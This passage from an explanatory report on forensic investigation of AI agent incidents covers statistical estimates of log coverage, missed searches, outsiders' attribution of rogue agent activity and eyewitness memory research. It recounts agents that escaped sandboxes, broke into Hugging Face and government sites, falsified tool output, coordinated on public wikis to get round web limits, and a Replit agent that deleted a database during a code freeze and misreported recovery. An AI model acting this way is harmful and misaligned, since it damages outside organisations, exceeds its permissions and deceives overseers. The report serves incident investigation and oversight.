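Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of n. If 93 of 100 sampled messages were traceable, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which the probability of 93 or more traceable messages is 2.5%. The upper end is the value of p at which the probability of 93 or fewer is 2.5%.

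| Sample | Traced | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| First set, attack messages, OpenAI's detailed search | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| First set, attack messages, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |
| Final set, author at least probably found | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to almost 100% |

The sample of fifteen gave little indication of whether the set contained most of the relevant transcripts or very few. The larger sample left little doubt that most were missing.

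From the final sample, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The difference is known agents' activity that resets or early endings removed from the transcripts. Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither is certain from the sample alone. For example, the sample would also be consistent with transcripts that contain only 88% of the activity. The team's separate estimate of the time lost to resets makes a figure above 90% more credible. The conclusion that the transcripts include nearly all the agents also rests partly on the simple search that OpenAI used to select them.

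The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in tracing messages. If the AI agent attributed some messages to the wrong author, the true coverage could be lower than the intervals indicate. The intervals also don't cover communication that never reached this board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that agents conducted through Artifactory. The team's understanding is consistent with that estimate, but the team did not investigate it carefully. The team and an OpenAI researcher also examined the roughly 18.8 million entries on the server that did not begin with "zz" and found nothing that looked like deliberate messages.

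The fuller set of transcripts changed both the team's estimate of coverage and its account of the incident. The team could now identify who wrote and read most messages, which let it follow projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. During this third visit, it also learned that agents had successfully falsified tool output.

### Estimating what neither record contains

Tracing messages shows how much of one record appears in another. Investigators can also compare two records to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

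Suppose an agent has deleted files throughout a company's systems. The file server's log contains 400 deletions, the backup system's log contains 500, and 250 deletions appear in both. The server's log therefore has half of the deletions that the backup log has. If it also has half of all the deletions that took place, the total must be about 800. In general, with n₁ events in one record, n₂ in the other and m in both, the estimated total is:

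N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 500 / 250 = 800

| | In the backup log | Not in the backup log |
|---|---|---|
| **In the server log** | 250 | 150 |
| **Not in the server log** | 250 | about 150 (estimated) |

Together the two logs contain 650 different deletions, so about 150 of the estimated 800 are in neither. If the method's assumptions hold, chance would rarely move the estimated total outside about 760 to 840.

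The estimate mainly assumes that the logs are statistically independent, meaning that a deletion's presence in one log doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. The estimate can be badly wrong if both logs miss the same events. If the agent made another 400 deletions during a network failure, when neither system was recording, the counts of 400, 500 and 250 would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 800. But the true total would be 1,200, with 550 deletions in neither log. The narrow range of 760 to 840 would make investigators too confident in the estimate.

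The same problem can arise without a total blackout if some events are harder to detect than others. Suppose an agent made 1,000 deletions, and each of two logs caught 80% of the 500 large ones but only 20% of the 500 small ones. Each log would then contain 500 deletions, and on average 340 would be in both. The formula would estimate about 735 deletions, which is more than a quarter too low. An agent that tries to avoid detection makes this error more likely, because an action that leaves little trace in one log may also leave little in the other.

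Errors in matching have the opposite effect. If the two systems' clocks disagree, investigators may not recognise that two entries describe the same deletion. If they matched only 200 of the 250 shared deletions, the estimated total would rise from 800 to 1,000. Correcting the clocks before counting the overlap helps prevent this error.

Two files may not be independent sources if the same software writes both. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found that OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, leaves a full transcript of each session on a computer's disk and separate runtime logs in a temporary directory. Comparing them could reveal that someone had edited one. But because OpenClaw produces both, a crash could interrupt both at once, so the overlap between them would be a poor measure of how much is missing. The log of an email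 provider or another outside service would be a better second source.

The July transcripts and the message board were much closer to independent, because different systems stored them. However, OpenAI found the final set of transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both. Tracing more messages would never reveal such an agent, but investigators could look for one by taking a random sample of the 17,000 attacker events in Hugging Face's own log and tracing those to transcripts.

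### How a search can miss a whole incident

Investigators usually search a very large archive by first selecting the transcripts that could be relevant and then looking for misconduct in those. Mistakes in the selection are harder to notice because nobody reads the transcripts that were left out.

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained access. It describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The review began on 23 July, and staff had identified all three incidents by the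 next day.

The 141,006 runs did not include every run with possible internet access, because the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's system and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials and read personal information about one individual.

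Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident. It also changed the timeline, because the first report had dated the earliest incidents to April and this one took place in January. The original count of three was correct for the transcripts Anthropic had searched, but too low for the period it appeared to cover.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of subagents (helper agents started by another agent). Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this selected, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Less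 serious incidents may therefore still exist.

Checking whether a search finds known incidents again is sensible, but four incidents is a small sample. A search that missed half of such incidents would still have about a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so a search that works for them could fail on a different kind of incident. For example, the first stage could miss a run in which the model reached an outside system but no public address appeared in the transcript.

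Random sampling would not help much here because serious incidents are extremely rare. It worked well for the July messages because the share of them that the transcripts contained was large enough to estimate from 100 examples. If investigators read 3,000 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, up to about 0.1% of the rest, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain one.

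Investigators would learn more by adding invented incidents of several kinds to the archive and counting how many the search finds. They can also run a second search with different criteria. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another scan of recent internal evaluations, which looked for models escaping from their sandboxes. Running both searches on the same transcripts could reveal incidents that either one alone would miss, because a model can reach the internet through an open connection without escaping, as happened in the four known incidents, or escape into an internal network without reaching the internet.

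## What can outsiders reconstruct without the developer's logs?

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had stored them. Outsiders usually have to work from the traces an agent leaves on other systems, such as server logs, wiki edits or archived web pages. In 2026, a victim company, several volunteers and a nonprofit could usually tell from such traces what an agent had done and what it was looking for, but they had more trouble establishing who was running it.

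### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, six days after OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack. It covers about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of the detail comes from a code sandbox on a third company's infrastructure, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Willison (2026) identifies the company as Modal. In a summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It matched the logged actions to commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with its own server logs. The agents had encrypted much of the code they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it with help from the AI model GLM-5.2.

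The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. The comparison with Hugging Face's server logs makes the reconstruction more credible, but only for actions that reached those servers. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's announcement for its account of the agents' escape from OpenAI's environment. Because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs, the 17,600 figure is a minimum.

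Hugging Face also had to infer the motive, and concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test solutions. Its best evidence is that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks. A thief looking for valuable data would probably have taken more. However, OpenAI had already said its models were trying to solve the evaluation, so Hugging Face's conclusion is not fully independent.

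OpenAI's August report gives the same motive and adds details the victim could not see. The Hugging Face summary refers to "the agent", but according to OpenAI there were multiple agents, which came from several evaluation runs, ran on two models and shared stolen credentials. Agents that share credentials and a base can easily look like a single attacker to the victim.

### Messages on a German wiki

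*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 4 September 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on DSE wiki, an old German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers and a group called the Nightingale Collective used the wiki's edit history to restore pages that its moderator had deleted. The wiki reliably saves only edits of more than 64 characters, so a few deleted pages are lost.

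The task was the easiest thing to establish, because the agents wrote about it constantly. They had to answer a timed series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts on the web. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read websites, but they found a way to write to them and used the wiki to pool answers.

The researchers had several clues to the operator. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, roughly half the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Usernames are self-reported, though, and these agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. A Reuters report carried by Euronext mentions cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses, but this is weak evidence because other customers can rent the same servers.

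The visits to the wiki were better evidence. Network addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, after posting on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. This was more than two months before the story became public, so the visitors were not responding to news coverage. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

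Von Arx and colleagues also infer that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably intervened. The timing fits, but the moderator had been deleting pages since at least 19 June, which might have driven the agents away. That is unlikely, because similar traffic through urlquery.net, a security service, collapsed on the same day, and a wiki moderator could not have caused that. The agents' task may instead have ended on schedule, which would explain the drop on both sites. Outsiders can't rule this out without OpenAI's records, nor can they tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

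Outsiders also can't tell from the posts how many agents took part. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 distinct names, but an agent can use more than one name, and several agents can share the same name.

Both OpenAI and the researchers regard the wiki activity as separate from the July attack. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nevertheless connects the two through the July agents' "zz" prefix. On the wiki, an agent had given a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ" so that a moderator deleting pages alphabetically would reach it last, and Mowshowitz thinks this explains where the prefix came from. That is plausible, but a shared habit does not show that the two groups were in contact, since they could have picked it up in training or invented it separately.

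### More websites and an earlier date

The report led researchers to search for other sites, and by 9 September they had identified at least 12 more, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). Agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with someone's access key.

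Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) based a similar count on six independent investigations. Their agreement is reassuring, but investigators who start from the same published report can make the same assumptions about what an OpenAI agent's traces look like. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

One of the volunteers, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, found earlier activity on Hugging Face itself. According to *再添新线索* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts there as early as 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way into the network, but saw no evidence of a break-in.

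OpenAI replied that its August report had already covered the events of 13 May, and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. The August report describes an agent that used an exposed Hugging Face user token that day while looking for a protein database file. OpenAI thus confirmed the date and its agents' involvement, but the researchers believed the activity went further than the report described. Neither side found a link to the July attack.

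### Records of web scans

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of scans that agents apparently ran on urlquery.net, a site that checks web addresses for security threats, to get round limits on their web access. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, found the scans in the site's public records.

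The team is fairly confident about scans going back to 6 March, when an agent seems to have been looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Each time one approach failed, the agent tried a more elaborate one. The last approach reappeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many of them for data that the wiki agents had also wanted. The team is less confident about some bursts of requests in November 2025 for theme park and Thai government data, which were simpler and less distinctive of the same agents.

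The records also contain attempts to hack three data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but warned that a successful one could have gone through a private scan or another route.

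On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an agent had gained access to non-public government information. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably overlaps with the incident they found. If so, the warning was justified, because the public records contained the failed attempts but not the access that mattered most.

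### From a trace to an operator

Attribution involves several separate questions, and an investigator can answer one with confidence while knowing almost nothing about another.

| Question | Useful evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | New approaches after each failure, messages about its task | Ordinary scripts, people imitating agents |
| Which model? | Session files, the developer's transcripts | The name an agent gives itself |
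| Which operator? | Network addresses, account records, the operator's confirmation | Shared cloud servers, another customer using the same model |
| What task? | Repeated queries that match a known question | Several groups running the same public test |

Outsiders can answer some questions more firmly than others. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's next investigation, examined requests sent through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, more than 200,000 of them went to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. That averages more than two requests a second, which points to a program, but it could have been an ordinary script rather than an AI agent.

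The evidence about the task is much stronger. DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google, includes a question about school counsellors and race-related harassment in four southern states in the 2017–2018 school year. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used some combination of the website's codes for that year, race-based bullying and those four states.

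In one published example, the first ten digits after "oai" in the tag are a Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and correspond to 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June. The archive dated the request 17 seconds later, so a program almost certainly generated the tag as it sent the request. The letters "oai" suggest OpenAI, but anyone could put them in a tag.

The match with DeepSearchQA doesn't identify the operator either, because anyone can run a public benchmark. An October entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, none of them made by OpenAI, trying to get round website restrictions during public benchmark runs. The case for OpenAI as the operator in June rested on the tag and on the resemblance to activity OpenAI had already confirmed. It became stronger with the company's own disclosure about government websites, which DiMolfetta (2026)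 reported on 25 September in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about a similar case in Canada, which they do not confidently attribute to OpenAI. The archive had captured 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained attempted attacks. The archive, tactics and timing all matched the activity attributed to OpenAI, but there was no comparable tag. Their caution seems right, since another operator's agents could discover the same free service when they needed the same kind of data.

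Outsiders can identify the model correctly and still blame the wrong organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A victim who recognised Mythos 5 might have blamed Anthropic, even though the institute was running the agent.

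Outsiders can sometimes recover much more. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a compromised server that an attacker was using to launch further attacks. The attacker had installed Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on the server, so it held their full session logs, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning. From these logs, outsiders could identify the tools and tell that a person had ordered the attacks. Most victims can't get such logs, because the agent runs on a machine they can't access.

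From 4 September, anyone could download the wiki posts and imitate their style, or direct their own agent to the same websites. Traces are therefore better evidence if an independent system dated them before then. Transluce's latest urlquery scans are from 16 September, so imitation is harder to rule out for those than for the scans from March.

### When the model and operator remain unknown

Some of Transluce's entries describe only the task. One from 14 October lists searches of historical newspapers in five archives, made through urlquery.net, as a possible new task for agents. Another, from 4 October, describes using public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of very difficult questions. Both entries are marked "Model and operator unknown".

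That label is more useful than a guess. In the Garner case the task is unusually clear, but an AI company, a university or a hobbyist could have set it. OpenAI's agents had used urlquery.net before, which is a reason to ask the company about the case but not enough to attribute the task to it.

The scanned web addresses are often long and unusual, so a developer could search for their exact text in any transcripts it had kept. A match would identify the run, the model and the instructions.

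A lack of developers coming forward is weak evidence that none was responsible. Agents had also carried out malicious activity in May and June on RubyGems, a site that distributes open-source software. The ifeng report cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's staff did not realise that their own AI was behind it until the Nightingale Collective found it.

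## How far can the people involved be trusted to remember what happened?

Even a developer with complete logs has to ask its staff some questions. The logs may not show whether the person who approved a command had read it, or why an engineer dismissed an alert. Honest people can answer such questions wrongly. Psychologists have spent decades studying how this happens, mainly by testing people who watched films of crimes and accidents.

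### How a question can change a memory

When people remember an event, they reconstruct it from what they noticed at the time, what they have learned since and what they expect of such events. They often can't tell which parts came from which source.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, found that changing one word in a question could change people's answers. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked each student how fast the cars were going, using one of five verbs in the question.

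| "About how fast were the cars going when they ... each other?" | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| smashed into | 40.8 mph |
| collided with | 39.3 mph |
| bumped into | 38.1 mph |
| hit | 34.0 mph |
| contacted | 31.8 mph |

The researchers knew the true speed in four of the films. On average, students estimated 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40 mph crashes. The verb changed the estimates more than doubling the actual speed did.

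An unsure student might have taken "smashed" as a hint and guessed a higher speed. To find out whether the word also changed the memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 students about speed using the word "smashed" and 50 using "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group that was not asked about speed.

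This famous experiment has little direct support from later replications. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists only one attempt. That 2017 experiment used a collision in sport, and the wording made no difference. Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, describes a much larger replication now under way in about 20 languages. When Zwaan interviewed Loftus for the project, Loftus recalled that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of them may have combined a real sound with the suggestion in the question, which is a milder error than inventing the glass. But that recollection is itself more than fifty years old, so it may also be inaccurate.

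Many other studies support the broader finding that misleading information can alter a witness's memory. An interviewer can easily apply this by asking an engineer "What did you notice about the agent that afternoon?" instead of "When did you realise the agent had escaped?", which implies that there was an escape and that the engineer ought to have realised it.

### When witnesses talk to each other

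Talking to other witnesses can also change what a person remembers. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) had pairs of people watch videos of the same event. Each person's video contained some details that the partner's did not. Some pairs discussed the event, and the others were not allowed to. Everyone then took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported details they could only have learned from the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

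According to FORRT's *Eyewitness memory following discussion*, researchers repeated a related experiment in ten countries and found the effect in every one.

In Gabbert and colleagues' experiment, a detail that a witness picked up from a partner could be true, since the partner had seen it. It would still mislead an investigator, who would count two witnesses to something only one person saw. If two engineers agree about an alert after discussing it, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single account.

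People are more likely to adopt somebody else's version of events if that person seems confident or well informed, or if disagreeing would be awkward. A senior engineer's mistaken account could therefore spread through a team quite easily. Many software companies review an incident at a meeting where staff put together a shared timeline, which works well for finding improvements but badly for collecting first accounts.

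### Knowing how it turned out

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff first demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Israeli students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence presenting one outcome as what had really happened, whether or not it had.

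In one comparison, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not. Two further experiments tested whether people could set aside what they had been told.

| What Fischhoff asked the students to do | Average rise for the reported outcome |
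|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 10.8 percentage points |
| Answer as if they did not know the outcome | 9.2 points |
| Answer as other students would who did not know it | 8.7 points |

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

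People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

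Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed replications. The failures may not be independent, because both studies also examined depressive symptoms and may have used the same data. Researchers have discussed hindsight bias in more than 800 papers on subjects from medical diagnoses to labour disputes, so the case for it does not depend on this one design.

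The bias especially affects judgements of responsibility. After the alert of 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym test. They now know that agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later, so if asked how serious the alert looked, they may remember more doubt than they felt. The investigator may also find it hard to believe that they had so little doubt. A ticket or chat message from 27 June would be much better evidence of what they thought.

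### How much does confidence tell an investigator?

As time passes, people also find it harder to recall precise details and to say where a detail came from. An engineer may remember restarting a service because of an alert, but not which alert or when.

In a field experiment by Palmer and colleagues (2013), witnesses identified a person less accurately overall after a week than they did immediately. But Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, point out that identifications made with high confidence were equally accurate at both times, so people whose memory had faded apparently tended to know it. That is a reason to ask witnesses how sure they are, although many psychologists and courts had come to regard the answer as nearly useless. New Jersey's jury instructions, for example, call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator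 of accuracy".

This older view relied partly on low correlations between confidence and accuracy, often below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Wixted and Wells argue that the correlation is a poor guide. Suppose 100 witnesses are very sure and 97 of them are right, while another 100 are unsure and 64 of them are right. In total, 161 are right and 39 are wrong, and the correlation is:

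r = (97 × 36 − 3 × 64) / √(100 × 100 × 161 × 39) ≈ 0.42

That looks unimpressive, but the unsure witnesses are wrong twelve times as often.

The percentages in this example are close to the real ones. Wixted and Wells reanalysed experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick the culprit from a lineup. Across 15 experiments with comparable confidence scales, suspects identified with low confidence were the real culprit 63.7% of the time, and those identified with high confidence 97.1% of the time. Guessing would usually have given 50%. These results apply to a witness's first test under what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions:

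- The lineup contains only one suspect, and the police know that everyone else in it is innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence at the moment of the identification.

Without these conditions, high confidence can be a much weaker sign of accuracy. In several experiments where the suspect stood out, highly confident witnesses were right only about 66% to 88% of the time. Praise from an officer afterwards also makes mistaken witnesses more confident and changes how confident they remember having been.

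In a well-known example, Jennifer Thompson hesitated over police photographs for nearly five minutes before identifying Ronald Cotton with the words "I think this is the guy". After the police encouraged her, Thompson was certain at the trial in 1985. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence proved his innocence. In 2000 Thompson wrote of that first identification, "I was completely confident."

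In *Convicting with confidence?* (2020), Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues object to applying the laboratory figures to real cases. They argue that nobody knows whether the mistaken witnesses in wrongful convictions were almost always unsure at first, as some researchers had claimed. Garrett had obtained the trial records of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had misidentified and DNA later cleared. Witnesses testified in only 34 of the trials that they had been unsure at first, and even then they were relying on memory. Only four cases had a recording of the full identification procedure.

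Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that contamination can happen before the first test. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a shop clerk. In hospital, the clerk reads a newspaper report of a similar assault, sees a photograph of the man arrested for it, and decides that this man was the attacker. The clerk then picks him out of a police lineup with high confidence. The lineup is officially the first identification test, but the clerk's memory already includes the photograph.

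Still, both sides treat low initial confidence as a serious warning and confidence in the courtroom as unreliable. Wixted and Wells later wrote *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* with two of their critics, Loftus and Garrett. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes Wixted's reason for testing only once: "once a memory is contaminated, there is no way to decontaminate it".

The objection that memory may be contaminated before the first interview matters most for agent incidents, because staff will often have read alerts, chat messages and logs by then. An investigator should find out what a person had already seen before giving weight to a confident answer.

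The 97% figure does not apply to such interviews. Wixted and Wells included only studies of recognising faces, not recalling details. They also excluded witnesses who picked one of the innocent stand-ins, since the police would know at once that those witnesses were wrong. In one of the studies, counting these mistakes lowered the most confident witnesses' accuracy to about 85%. An investigator usually has no comparable way to spot an engineer's mistaken memory of an alert. The investigator could show the engineer the real alert among similar ones from other days, and ask which they saw and how sure they are.

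### Getting a fuller account

An interviewer can do more than avoid leading questions. The cognitive interview, which psychologists developed for the police in the 1980s, is a set of techniques for helping a cooperative witness remember more. With an engineer who was on call during an incident, it could go like this:

1. The interviewer explains that the engineer should do most of the talking, mention even trivial details, and say "I don't know" instead of guessing.
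2. The engineer thinks back to the situation before describing anything: where they were sitting, which windows were open on the screen, what they were busy with when the alert arrived.
3. The engineer gives a complete account without interruption.
4. The interviewer asks open questions about each part, using the engineer's own words and adding no new facts.
5. The engineer goes through the events in another order, for example backwards from the moment they stopped the agent. This makes it harder to fill gaps with what normally happens.
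6. The interviewer may ask the engineer to describe the events from a colleague's position. This step risks inviting speculation, so an investigator might well leave it out.
7. The interviewer goes over the account with the engineer, who corrects it.

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 65 experiments from 25 years of research. It found that the cognitive interview produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. An earlier meta-analysis, also called *The cognitive interview*, covered nearly 2,500 people and found the same pattern, with correct details rising by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect ones by 0.28.

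The method has also worked outside the laboratory. Simply Psychology's *Cognitive Interview Technique* describes a field study in which Miami robbery detectives trained in a later version of it obtained 46% more statements from witnesses, with over 90% accuracy.

Investigators can accept a few extra errors when they can check each detail against a log. The errors matter more when the witness is the only source, for instance on what a manager said in a corridor.

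A full interview requires time and a trained interviewer, and a large incident may involve dozens of staff. *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher) tested an alternative called the self-administered interview, a booklet of instructions and open questions that witnesses complete alone, soon after the event. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) found that it elicits more correct details than other written formats, but with slightly lower accuracy.

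Filling in the booklet may not preserve the memory for later. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson tested this in two experiments with 114 and 141 people (*The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*). The booklet improved immediate recall compared with a plain written account, but it did not increase the amount of correct information people gave one to two weeks later. Investigators should therefore keep the early statement and rely on it, even if a later interview produces a smoother story.

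### The operator, the approver and the engineer

None of the experiments above involved people running an AI agent. The participants watched films, picked faces from lineups or read about historical events and patients in therapy, and the Miami study involved witnesses to real robberies. An agent's operator, by contrast, takes part in the events, mostly reads text, and may fear blame. Operators may remember an instruction better because they wrote it, or confuse one approval with many others that looked the same. The findings are good reasons for caution, but the percentages may not hold for operators.

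The transcript normally contains the operator's instruction, so investigators rarely need to rely on the operator's memory of its wording. That memory matters for establishing what the operator meant, but hindsight can distort it. After an agent deletes the wrong files, the operator may sincerely remember having had a narrower task in mind. Messages they sent to colleagues before the deletion can help to check this.

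A person who approved an action without reading it has no memory of its content for an interviewer to recover. They can still describe their habits, how many requests they were getting and what they believed the agent was doing. The log may show how quickly they clicked. Before telling the person how the action turned out, investigators should ask how carefully they read the request. In lineup experiments, witnesses who were told they had chosen correctly remembered paying more attention to the culprit. An approver who learns that an action was harmless might likewise remember reading the request more carefully.

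An engineer who has studied the log since the incident can often explain it best, but can no longer independently confirm it. If the engineer says that the agent opened a file at 14:05 and the log has the same time, the engineer may be remembering the log. Their account is more useful for things the log doesn't cover, such as why a permission existed or who they called.

An agent's summary can contaminate a memory in the same way, and operators often see it first. Suppose an agent tidying a company's database asks the operator for permission to "remove unused tables". The operator clicks "approve", and the agent deletes the table of customer addresses. It then wrongly reports that the operator confirmed the address table was no longer needed.

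| Source | Did the operator agree to delete the address table? |
|---|---|
| Approval log | The request did not name any table |
| Agent's summary | Yes, the operator confirmed that it was no longer needed |
| Operator, before reading the summary | "I approved some kind of clean-up. I don't remember any table names." |
| Operator, three days after reading it | "I think I said the address table could go." |

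If the log recorded only that the operator had clicked "approve", an investigator who arrived on the third day would have two matching accounts, both of which came from the agent. The operator would be sincere, and could easily be more confident than on the first day. Not every operator would mistake the agent's account for their own memory, just as most of the students who heard "smashed" did not report broken glass. But the investigator could not tell from the later statement alone whether this operator had.

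The research supports the following order of work:

1. **Separate the people.** Ask those involved not to discuss the events, and not to read the log or the agent's summary, until they have given an account. Staff who are stopping the damage have to do both, and containment comes first. Even they can often write down a few lines before opening the log.
2. **Note what each person has already seen.** Ask what they have read or heard about the incident, when, and from whom. The access history of a document or chat channel can help to check the answer.
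3. **Take a free account.** Let each person write or tell the story in their own words, then ask open questions. Record how sure they are of each important point at the time they make it.
4. **Show the records.** Bring them in one at a time, and record what the person says about each as a new statement, leaving the original account unchanged.

People often revise their accounts when they see the records. An entry may remind them of something they experienced, or it may supply a detail that they then seem to remember. The revised account helps explain the records, but only the original can count as separate evidence of what happened.

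## Can an agent's own account of what it did be believed?

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with thousands of entries. Its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to Lemkin's posts, which the AI Incident Database quotes, the rollback worked.

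The agent reported the deletion correctly but was wrong about the damage. It could see the deletion in its own commands, but whether a rollback would work depended on Replit's backups, so it would have had to test the rollback or check the documentation to find out. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent either had made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. An investigator can't tell which from the answer alone.

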